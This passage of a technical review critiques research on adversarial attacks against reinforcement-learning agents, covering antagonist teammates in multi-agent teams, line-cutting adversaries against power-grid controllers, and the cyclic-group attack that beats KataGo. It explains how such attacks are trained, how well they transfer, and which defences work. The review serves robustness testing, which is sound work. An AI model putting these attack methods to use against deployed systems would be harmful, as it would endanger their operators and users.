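The survey's other entries are correct. The attack is black-box and reward-based, and its victims used DQN and QMIX. Phan and colleagues call their model a stochastic game, but each agent gets its own observations, so POSG is the right label.

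### Changing the number of antagonists

ARTS requires the tester to choose a ratio before training, although nobody knows in advance how many members will fail. A follow-up paper, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), introduces RADAR, which draws a new ratio at random for every ten episodes. RADAR also trains only one side at a time, switching between protagonists and antagonists after each set of ten.

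Changing the size of each side causes a problem for QMIX, whose mixing network expects a fixed number of inputs. RADAR therefore adds up the values for the individual agents:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{protagonists}} Q_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_{\text{pro}}}{N}\, G\right]$$

$N_{\text{pro}}$ is the number of protagonists and $G$ is their total discounted reward. A sum can have any number of terms, so the same method works for every ratio of protagonists to antagonists. The fraction $N_{\text{pro}}/N$ keeps episodes with few antagonists, where rewards are high, from dominating the training. The antagonists learn from the negative of the same quantity.

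According to the paper, RADAR draws the ratio of antagonists uniformly between 0 and 1 and rounds the number of antagonists up. For a team of four, this would leave no protagonists in a quarter of the draws and would almost never produce a team with no antagonists, so anyone reimplementing RADAR should check how the code rounds.

The evaluation is more careful than the one for ARTS. Before training the teams they compared, Phan and colleagues built a fixed set of test partners, some cooperative and some antagonistic, with ratios of ¼, ½ and ¾. Every team faced the same partners and was scored on its worst result. For the four-agent factory, they also worked out the best result any team could achieve when the antagonists block the entrance.

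The experiments used this factory, another with 16 agents, and two predator-prey games. RADAR had the best worst-case score in three of the four environments, and several ordinary cooperative methods matched it in the four-predator game. With cooperative partners, RADAR scored slightly below the cooperative methods in three environments and above them in the 16-agent factory. However, the antagonists in the test set came from a fixed-ratio version of RADAR, so only the RADAR teams had practised against similar opponents.

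The results also support the objection to fixed ratios. In the four-agent factory, training without antagonists gave better results on average than a ratio of ½, but with 16 agents the ratio of ½ did better. When a single protagonist trained against everyone else, performance again rose quickly and then declined. Phan and colleagues explain that the antagonists eventually learn to stall the lone protagonist, which then has nothing useful to learn from.

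### Aiming one member at a particular team

ARTS and RADAR produce general-purpose antagonists. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead train one team member against a specific frozen team. They want the attacker to lead the others into working together badly, not just to stop helping.

The attacker maximises

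$$r_t^{\text{AMI}} = r_t^{\alpha} + \lambda I_t$$

where $r_t^{\alpha}$ is its ordinary reward for the team's failure, $I_t$ measures its influence on the other members, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the original adversarial policy attack applied to a team.

The method computes $I_t$ in three steps. First, a network learns to predict each victim's next action from the state and all agents' current actions. A second learning agent, which the paper calls the targeted adversarial oracle, then picks a harmful target action for each victim. Finally, the method averages the victim's predicted behaviour over the attacker's possible actions, and assigns a higher $I_t$ the closer this average is to the target. The oracle learns from the attack's success, so it can choose bold targets for victims that are easy to influence and modest ones for the rest.

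A more obvious measure of influence is *mutual information*, the amount that the attacker's action reveals about a victim's next action:

$$I(a^\alpha; a^\nu) = H(a^\nu) - H(a^\nu \mid a^\alpha)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $a^\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a^\nu$ is the victim's next one. Both terms also depend on the state and the victims' current actions. An attacker can raise this number without influencing anyone by choosing actions that match what the victim was going to do anyway, which makes the last term small. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term. When they put it back, the attack did worse than the original adversarial policy in one of the robot tasks.

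During training, the attacker has access to the full state, the victims' actions and its own reward. Once deployed, it has only its own past observations and actions. It never sees the victims' weights or rewards, and it can't choose which team member to control.

| Method | Opponents during training | What building the attack requires | What using it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | A team that is also learning | A simulator that shows the full state and all actions | Replacing a chosen share of the team |
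| RADAR | A team that is also learning, with a varying number of antagonists | A simulator, the agents' observations and actions, and the team's reward | Replacing any number of members |
| Adversarial minority influence | The frozen victims | Running the victims in a simulator that shows the full state and all actions | Controlling one member |

The victims trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. The attack was tested on six StarCraft II tasks and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of a simulated robot, and it beat all competing attacks in ten of the twelve. In one StarCraft battle, the attacker split the team so that some members reached the enemy early and died before the others arrived. The survivors then spread their fire over many enemies, although concentrating it would have worked better.

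Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. In ten trials per method, it outperformed every other attack by a statistically significant margin. The other attackers drove away and the remaining robots gathered as usual, whereas the new attacker got one robot to join it.

That effect is real, but much smaller than the paper implies when it describes one attacker misleading the majority. The objectives also mix two kinds of harm. In StarCraft, the attacker earns reward for its own side's losses, and at one point it moved towards the enemy to get itself killed. In the gathering task, it can score well just by driving off. In the joint-control tasks, a hostile joint can slow the robot down without fooling any of the others. A tester could separate these effects by also running the team with one member switched off. Any damage beyond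 that seen in this run would have to come from what the attacker does.

### Holding out and recovering

Phan and colleagues describe their teams as resilient. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this work runs two properties together. They define *robustness* as the reward a team earns while a disturbance continues, and *resilience* as the reward it earns after the disturbance stops, starting from the state in which it was left:

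$$J^{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \qquad J^{\text{resilience}} = \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the disturbance and $s_u$ is the state of the system at time $t_u$, when the disturbance ends. The antagonists in ARTS and RADAR stay for the whole episode, so by these definitions they test robustness. To test resilience, one could let an antagonist act for the first 20 steps, put the original member back, and see whether the team recovers.

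The study covers 18 tasks in four settings: robot hands, groups of quadcopters, traffic lights and voltage control in a power grid. Its total of 82,620 experiments is the product of 18 tasks, 34 training set-ups, 5 random seeds and 27 tests. Most of these are repeated tests of the same agents, so the number of trained teams is closer to 3,060.

Six of the 13 disturbances alter observations, six alter actions and one changes physical properties such as mass. The disturbance most like an antagonist is a learned hostile policy with a 20% share in one agent's actions. An ARTS antagonist has complete control of an agent's actions, so a team that copes with the study's hostile policy could still fail an ARTS test.

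Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best also tended to be the most robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances got stronger. Results for one kind of disturbance poorly predicted results for another, and results for a small disturbance to every agent poorly predicted results for a large one to a single agent. Li and colleagues overstate this by calling the results uncorrelated, since their statistical tests show that the correlations differ between groups, not that they are zero. A team that tolerates noisy sensors still needs a separate test with a hostile teammate.

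Training settings mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm, and in 9 of the 18 tasks they mattered more. Sharing one network among all the agents, a common way to speed up training, often made teams less robust. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These figures are probably optimistic, because the study used these same measures to choose the settings. Still, a result against "a MAPPO team" may not apply to a MAPPO team with different settings, and the survey's column of attacked algorithms doesn't show these differences.

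### Hidden attackers and failures without one

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies teams in which some members secretly replace their own part of the team's plan. The team sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but never learns which members are compromised or what they did.

Attackers are much more dangerous if they see the team's plan first. Suppose a team has to send a delivery down one of two aisles, and a compromised robot can block either. If the robot knows the plan, it can block the team's aisle every time. If it must choose without knowing, a team that picks an aisle at random gets through half the time. Sun and Wang prove that randomising doesn't help a team whose attackers see its plan, but may be necessary when they don't. ARTS antagonists choose their moves at the same time as everyone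 else, so ARTS doesn't test how a team copes with an insider who knows its plan.

Sun and Wang also prove a limit on what a team can learn from experience. If $m(\pi)$ is its expected reward against the attacker it actually faced, and $W(\pi)$ is its expected reward against the worst possible attacker, then

$$W(\pi) \le m(\pi)$$

The gap can be large and impossible to detect. Two situations can produce identical records even though, in at least one of them, the team does much worse against the worst attacker than it could. For example, if a compromised robot stays idle throughout a trial, the record contains no information about the aisle it could have blocked. The same limit applies to tests with antagonists and to failed attacks with adversarial policies.

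These attacks all take place after training or, in Sun and Wang's setting, against a team that a central learner controls. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead addresses hostile agents that corrupt the information other agents use to learn. It cites earlier findings that even one such agent can seriously disrupt a team's training. Testing a trained team with antagonists won't reveal this weakness.

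A team can also fail when every member is doing its best. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method for finding starting conditions in which this happens. Agents with a shared reward should roughly agree on how well an episode will go. If one agent's best action has a Q-value of 100 and another's has a Q-value of 20, at least one of these estimates is wrong, and the agents may be about to choose conflicting actions. DisQ runs episodes only from starting conditions where the gap exceeds a threshold. Checking the gap takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

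In four benchmark environments, DisQ found more failures than random testing or a genetic search in most of the configurations tested. It counts any unusually low reward as a failure, so some of these cases may be one agent's mistake rather than a breakdown in coordination. It also misses disagreements that arise later in the episode.

Unlike antagonists, DisQ needs access to the agents' Q-values, and those values must be comparable between agents. That rules out most MAPPO teams, whose members usually share a single value estimate. It probably rules out QMIX teams as well. QMIX trains only the combined value to predict the team's reward, so nothing makes the individual values agree, even when the team is working well.

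## Attacking an agent without access to it: transfer between agents

If the supplier of the warehouse robot withdrew the sealed program, the company would have to train an adversary against a substitute and hope it also worked on the real robot. Phan and colleagues' antagonists harmed teams they hadn't trained with, but the survey's table lists only the power-grid attack by Pan and colleagues as a transfer attack.

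### Three kinds of transfer

The word "transfer" covers three claims of increasing difficulty:

- **To another training run.** The substitute and the target use the same algorithm in the same environment and differ only in their random seeds.
- **To another algorithm.** The environment is the same, but the target learned in a different way and often has a different network. Transfer between Go programs is of this kind.
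- **To another task.** The target works somewhere else, such as a warehouse with a different layout.

Agents trained in separate runs of the same algorithm gather similar experience, so they may lack experience of the same situations. Some attacks can't even be tried on another task. The power-grid adversary, for example, chooses from a numbered list of power lines, and line 12 on one grid doesn't correspond to line 12 on another.

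Any kind of transferred attack needs to be compared with both a direct attack on the target and random disturbances under the same limits. The first comparison shows how much less effective the attack is after transfer. If random disturbances work just as well, the attacker didn't need a substitute.

### Cutting lines on a simulated grid

Pan and colleagues used agents from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in simulated grid control. Every five minutes, an agent can rearrange the connections inside substations and adjust the output of generators. It must keep the current in every line below that line's limit. When a line goes out of service, its power flows through the other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. This can continue until there is a blackout.

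The adversary can disconnect a line at most once every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It can attack only about a sixth of the lines, and Pan and colleagues excluded any whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The adversary is trained with PPO, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. An episode lasts up to 864 steps, or three days.

The main victims were KAIST and PARL, two competition winners from 2020. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout. The two agents ran on different "118-bus" grids, each of which has 36 substations and 59 lines and is part of a standard 118-bus test network.

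| Attack | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, 118-bus grid | PARL, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Random disconnection cut survival from 738 steps to 55, and the learned adversary cut it to 35, so random attacks account for 97% of the lost survival time. The learned adversary's nine-step lead over random attacks that favour loaded lines could be chance, since the standard errors are 4 and 6. Its lead in reward is clearer (−80.8 compared with −69.7). With attacks 50 steps apart, though, an agent that lasts 35 to 55 steps has usually faced only one or two of them, which left little opportunity to detect a better attack's advantage.

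The PARL result is stronger evidence that learning helped the adversary. PARL, which won a competition that included attacks on lines, survived random attacks for 104 steps, but the learned adversary caused a blackout after seven. On the small grid, too, survival time under the learned adversary was half that under random attacks.

Pan and colleagues also allowed far more frequent attacks than the competition did, nearly six per day. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the competition's opponent, which disconnected one line per day for four hours. It chose the line at random, favoring lines carrying more than their usual load. They limited the opponent because one that could cut a line at every step would be unrealistic and probably impossible to withstand. The designers of the next competition, in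 *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), also warn that too aggressive an opponent turns the task into an unrealistic game, and they kept to about one attack per day.

### Using the adversary on another agent

Pan and colleagues trained adversaries against three agents on the same grid and tried each adversary on all three. The agents were KAIST, NANYANG, which came third in the competition that KAIST won, and a basic D3QN agent. They learned in different ways, so the tests measure transfer between algorithms. The table gives each agent's reward, with the number of steps it survived in brackets. A reward of 0 is what an unattacked agent would get by doing nothing, and 100 is the best possible.

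| Adversary trained against | Reward of KAIST | Reward of NANYANG | Reward of D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.9 (790) | 2.7 (451) | −80.5 (128) |
| KAIST | −81.7 (18) | −64.9 (98) | −91.2 (27) |
| NANYANG | −49.2 (118) | −50.6 (186) | −92.2 (27) |
| D3QN | −23.1 (444) | −6.8 (409) | −94.1 (25) |

The adversary trained on KAIST hurt NANYANG more than NANYANG's own adversary did, so PPO evidently didn't find the best attack on NANYANG. Pan and colleagues describe an attack trained on the exact target as an upper bound on what a learned adversary can do, but that holds only for the best possible attack. If a direct attack works poorly, a tester could therefore try adversaries trained on other agents before concluding that the target is robust.

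The adversary trained on D3QN barely affected NANYANG, which scored −6.8 under attack and 2.7 without it. Pan and colleagues conclude that stronger agents produce stronger adversaries. This conclusion rests on only three agents, but it makes sense. The D3QN agent blacks out after 128 steps even without an attack, so attacking almost any line seems to work and the adversary learns little about which lines matter. An attacker who can build only a weak substitute for the target agent may therefore end up with an ineffective attack.

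The transfer table has no row for random disconnection, but the other experiments tested it on KAIST. Random attacks lowered KAIST's reward to −67.6, or to −72.1 when scored by the lowest of three runs, as in the transfer table. The two adversaries transferred to KAIST, trained on NANYANG and D3QN, both did less damage than that, so an attacker without access to KAIST would have done better to cut lines at random. Perhaps those adversaries had settled on a few lines that their own victims handled badly but KAIST handled well.

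There is no random-attack figure for NANYANG, so we can't tell whether the best transfer result, −64.9, beats random attacks either. Pan and colleagues infer from their results that hiding an agent's code is not a sufficient defence. That's true, but the random attacks alone show it. The case for learned transfer is much weaker than it first appears from the table.

Pan and colleagues report transfer results only for KAIST, NANYANG and D3QN, although both the survey and their introduction also list PARL among the agents attacked by transfer.

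### Retraining against a fixed adversary

Pan and colleagues then tried to make KAIST more robust. They trained it for 100 rounds without attacks and for another 100 against an adversary that no longer learned. They did this separately for three adversaries: one that attacked at random, one that favoured loaded lines, and the learned adversary. The table gives the agent's reward.

| Attacks during retraining | Tested with no attack | Tested with random lines | Tested with loaded lines favoured | Tested with the learned adversary |
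|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random lines | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
| Loaded lines favoured | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned adversary | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Retraining against the learned adversary raised the agent's reward under that adversary's attacks from −76.5 to −39.0, and its survival from 46 steps to 333. The agent also improved when unattacked, and completed all ten test episodes without a blackout. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain this, because agents trained against random attacks scored about the same as before when unattacked. Those agents also did slightly worse than the original against the learned adversary.

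The retrained agent also got much better at handling random attacks, which it hadn't practised against, so it must have learned more than the habits of one adversary. But Pan and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and the retrained runners of Gleave and colleagues had failed that test. The −39.0 is therefore only the agent's score against the adversary it had practised with.

Pan and colleagues did not alternate rounds of attack and retraining. They cite *Adversarial Policies* as evidence that such rounds converge slowly and add no robustness, which is an odd reading because *Adversarial Policies* retrained its victims only once and presented the result as encouraging for further rounds.

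### Weak lines or weak agents

Pan and colleagues think an adversary trained on one agent can work on another because it learns which lines are critical to the grid, rather than just exploiting one agent's quirks. They present this as a strength of the attack, but it could equally be a weakness for someone testing an agent. If losing a certain line brings down the grid whatever the controller does, the attack will transfer perfectly and the tester will learn nothing about any controller.

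*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports one such line on its benchmark grid, line 93, whose disconnection inevitably starts a cascade of failures within three steps. Pan and colleagues used other grids and removed the lines whose loss was immediately fatal, but a line that took three steps to cause a blackout might have passed their check.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the extreme case, in a cooperative game where players earn reward by collecting coins together. An ordinary adversarial policy reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins. The attack transferred perfectly, but because every victim scored zero, the results can't be used to tell the best victim from the worst.

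The power-grid results aren't as empty as that, for three reasons:

- The retrained KAIST agent lasted about seven times as long as the original under the same attacks on the same grid. Most of the blackouts that ended the original's episodes so early must have been avoidable, at least for a while.
- The adversary trained on D3QN cost KAIST 71 points and NANYANG fewer than 10. If the grid alone decided the outcome, the two losses should have been more alike.
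- Agents differ under the competition's own opponent. One of those that Omnes and colleagues compared scored 71 in a competition without attacks and 61 in one with them, while another fell from 58 to 19.

Omnes and colleagues also simulated the loss of each of ten attackable lines at every step. For all ten, an overload was less likely when their best agent ran the grid than when a simple baseline did. The way the agent has arranged the grid beforehand therefore partly determines how critical a line is. Most likely, the grid determines which lines are worth attacking and the agent determines how often an attack succeeds.

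To separate the two, a tester could replay each successful attack against a reference controller and discard those that the reference can't survive either. A suitable reference might be the controller from Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, which uses no learned policy and chooses actions by simulating what would happen next. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the 2026 competition. The controller deliberately keeps one attackable line disconnected, because the competition's opponent cancels an attack if any attackable line in the region is already out of service. The tester would have to disable this tactic first, since it wouldn't stop an adversary without that rule.

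The trick also shows why a good score against a fixed attack protocol is weak evidence of robustness. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such scores are also difficult to compare between studies, because the studies don't all let the opponent attack the same lines. In its own experiments on the 14-bus grid, agents still struggled under attack.

### A bystander who stops the robot

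Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid blaming the agent for a hard environment. In their simulation, a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a human moves about on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The human can't touch the robot, the boxes or the cart, so a good robot could ignore the human, and any harm the human does must come from the robot's reaction to what it observes. The observations are simple and exact: the positions of the robot, human, boxes and cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding.

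Five robots, identical except for their random seeds, trained with PPO alongside a human who moved at random. Three adversarial humans then trained against each robot, with the negative of the robot's reward as their own. A robot can earn at most 6, and loses a little for every step it takes. All five came close to the maximum with the random human. With their own adversaries, average rewards fell by as much as 126%, so some ended below zero. Typically the human loitered near a corner and the robot froze on its way to the second box.

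Lim and Soh tested transfer between training runs by trying each adversary on the robots it hadn't trained with. One adversary trained on the fourth robot cut the third robot's reward by 6.05, from nearly perfect to below zero. It also did more damage to the second robot than the adversaries trained on that robot, much like the KAIST adversary with NANYANG. The effect varied widely between robots, so an attacker with one substitute and one adversary couldn't predict how much damage the attack would do.

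The robots probably shared a weakness because of how they were trained. A human who takes each step in a random direction tends to stay near where they started, so none of the robots had much experience of a human standing in a corner. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, and so covered more of the area. These robots earned at least 5.27 on average with every adversary. They coped wherever the human stood, but they hadn't learned to ignore the human, since their networks still gave weight to the human's position.

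This defence is promising and takes little effort, but the evidence has two gaps. Lim and Soh don't make clear whether the adversaries in this test had trained against the new robots or only the old ones. They also don't report how the original robots performed with the wide-roaming human. If those robots also froze with that human, a tester could have found the fault without training an adversary.

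### Starting conditions, traffic and altered images

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) includes the comparison with random disturbances that the power-grid study lacks. Its attack produces natural adversarial examples, although the title calls it a perturbation. Before an episode of the cooking game Overcooked begins, the attack places up to three items, such as an onion or a dish, where a player could have put them. It uses the policy's gradients to choose the placements most likely to change the agent's actions.

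They trained five agents with each of two methods and tested every agent on starting conditions built against the other four. In all six kitchen layouts, the transferred attack did less damage than the direct one but more than random placements. Of the three studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that a natural attack can transfer to another training run and be worth the effort of building. Random placements were still very damaging. In one layout, agents given extra self-play training scored about 400 normally, 36 with random placements and 5 under direct attack.

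Agents trained with different algorithms can also fail in similar situations when no attack is transferred between them. Lin and colleagues mapped the starting conditions from which agents failed in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, testing three algorithms in each environment and eight different algorithms in total. Within each environment, the agents' failures clustered in similar regions, which mostly matched what makes the task hard, such as a high starting speed. Each agent also had scattered failures outside these regions. A tester who has only a substitute agent can therefore expect to learn about the clusters but may miss the target's scattered failures. Some starts in the clusters might also be too hard for any agent, in which case failing from them would not show a flaw in the target.

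In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) train an adversarial vehicle to cause collisions, then replay each collision with a model of a careful driver in place of the system under test. A collision counts against the system only if the careful driver would have avoided it.

| Adversarial vehicle tested on | Share of collisions a careful driver would have avoided |
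|---|---|
| The planner it trained against, in city traffic | 88.7% |
| A simpler version of that planner | 87.8% |
| A planner with a different design | 86.0% |
| Chinese highway traffic | 76.4% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% |

The vehicle was not retrained for any of the new settings. The last two rows come close to transfer to another task, which the other studies here don't attempt. But the percentages are shares of the collisions that happened, and the main results don't give the number of collisions per attempt, so an adversary that rarely hit the new planner could still score 86%. The results show that the collisions remained informative, but not how well the attack itself transferred. The careful driver in the model can only brake, which may partly explain the low figure for roundabouts, where swerving or yielding matters more.

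For perturbation attacks, transfer seems to depend heavily on how similar the agents are. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes a fixed pattern added to the camera images of four driving planners. The pattern hardly transferred between planners of different designs, but transferred partly between planners of the same family. In *ARB4WM* (2026), altered observations transferred between related agents, all of which plan with a learned model of their environment. The choice of source agent also mattered. The best one gave an average drop of about 0.76 and another gave only 0.55, where 1 means that the victim lost everything.

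Natural attacks might transfer between agent designs more easily, because every agent faces the same critical power line or awkwardly placed onion, whatever its network looks like. There have been too few experiments to tell. For example, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves to future work whether its adversaries would succeed against victims trained with another algorithm.

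## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots that lost to adversarial policies were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang and colleagues attacked a much stronger player, KataGo, the best freely available Go program. Their adversaries beat KataGo in nearly every game, but lost to human amateurs.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. The search budget is measured in *visits*, the number of positions examined per move.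 Wang and colleagues estimate that their main target, the strongest network of mid-2022, played like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

### A search that uses the victim's network

The attacker can query KataGo's network but can't read its weights. The adversary's own network is much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40. The adversary also searches before it moves.

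KataGo's normal search uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when it plays against itself. If the adversary did the same, it would predict KataGo's replies with a network that plays differently from KataGo's, and could miss the mistakes that KataGo is likely to make. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the two players' turns differently. At the adversary's turns, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

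$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after $c$, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability the adversary's network assigns to the move. $S(c)$ is the number of positions examined after $c$, and $S$ is the number examined from the current position. The second term favours promising moves that the search has seldom tried, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. On the victim's turns, the search draws a move from the victim network's probabilities.

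Suppose a trap wins unless the victim defends, and the victim's network chooses the defence one time in ten. This search values the trap at about 0.9, whereas a search based on the assumption that the victim will defend would value it near 0.

The method models the victim as playing without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. In some games it lost, the adversary could have captured a decisive group but delayed, because its search failed to predict that the victim would defend. A more accurate version runs a full search for the victim at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues tried this version on five positions where the adversary had missed a win against KataGo playing with a million visits. Simulating only 100 visits corrected the mistake in three of them, and 100,000 visits corrected all five.

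Even the version that uses less compute requires much more access to the victim than ordinary play provides. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that the adversary uses 600 search visits per move, about half of which call the victim's network. An attacker who could only play games against a closed program would have to use a stand-in for its network.

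The attacker's objective is to win by any margin. The game is a zero-sum stochastic game (SG), which becomes an MDP for the attacker because KataGo is frozen. Both players see the whole board, but the state must also include earlier moves because the rules forbid some repeated positions and KataGo's network takes recent moves as an input. In Standen and colleagues' table, the attack would be listed as black-box, reward-based and SG, with a "Yes" for transfer.

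### Training and compute

The adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game against a strong KataGo, so it trains on a curriculum. In the second, stronger attack described below, it first played an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After the adversary reached the mid-2022 network, most later stages doubled the victim's search budget, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary could learn even from lost games, because its network also trains on side tasks such as predicting which player will own each point.

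Wang and colleagues measure compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Training the first adversary took 20 GPU-days, and training the second took 2,223. They estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881, so the second adversary used about 14% as much compute as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later raised the KataGo estimate to 21,681 to account for its heavier searches in the later part of training, which lowers the figure to about 10%. A version of the second adversary from about halfway through its training, after 1,206 GPU-days, already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

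### An attack on passing

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The first adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in areas that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, apparently far ahead, and the adversary passes too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which suit computers because they need no judgement, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The scattered stones therefore prevent most of KataGo's territory from counting.

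This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won only 15% against KataGo with 8 visits, but 88% when it used the more accurate search. It could not exploit KataGo with 32 or more visits.

One objection is that the win depends entirely on the scoring rules. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would win easily. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on variants of the Tromp-Taylor rules, received the rules as an input, and had its options for human-style passing turned off. It therefore lost under the rules it was set up to use. Its network also badly misjudged the score under those rules. After KataGo's last move, the network typically predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was about to lose by 86.

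The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake, but the objection is right that the mistake is weak evidence of its skill at Go as people play it. The mistake was also easy to patch. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while it had useful moves left, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. The patch created a new weakness, because in some positions any move except a pass loses stones. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

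### An attack with rings of stones

The second adversary begins with a small group of stones that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones, called a *cyclic group*. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo can usually escape with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside, but it often rates its chance of winning above 99% until just before it loses the ring.

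Capturing stones works the same way under every common set of rules, so the objection to the passing attack does not apply. The cyclic attack also works against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary that trains against deeper searches learns to set up captures further in advance. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the losing move came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against shallower searches. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per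 move even on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the same empty points next to a ring of stones repeatedly, as if going around the ring more than once, and so judges the ring to be much safer than it is. Experiments support the narrower claim that the ring shape causes the error. Changing one or two stones to break a ring greatly changed the evaluations of many KataGo versions, even though it did not affect which groups could survive.

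### Weak against everyone else

A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the adversary had become a good player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

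In these games, the adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo, which probably made it play worse against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the adversary often failed even against other versions of KataGo. Either way, the adversary loses to novices, so it does not beat KataGo through general skill.

### Other programs and human attackers

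Wang and colleagues next tried the cyclic adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are far below the 97% against KataGo, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it kept predicting the wrong ones. A player of its level would normally have no chance against either program.

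The strategy transferred much better when a person played it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which the team did not run and which was the strongest KataGo-based program available on KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. With the same method, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

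Pelrine needed only ordinary play to use the attack, but finding it took query access and thousands of GPU-days. Keeping a program's network private therefore doesn't protect it if someone can find the weakness in a similar public program. Tencent's FineArt is one program with a private network.

### Three defences and the renewed attacks

Since December 2022, KataGo has trained partly on cyclic positions. Wu hand-picked positions from the adversary's games, and about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from them, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

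Tseng and colleagues retested this defence on later networks and added two defences of their own. The table's compute column compares each new adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with its victim's. The other columns give the adversary's win rate at three search budgets, where reported.

| Defence | Renewed attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
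|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
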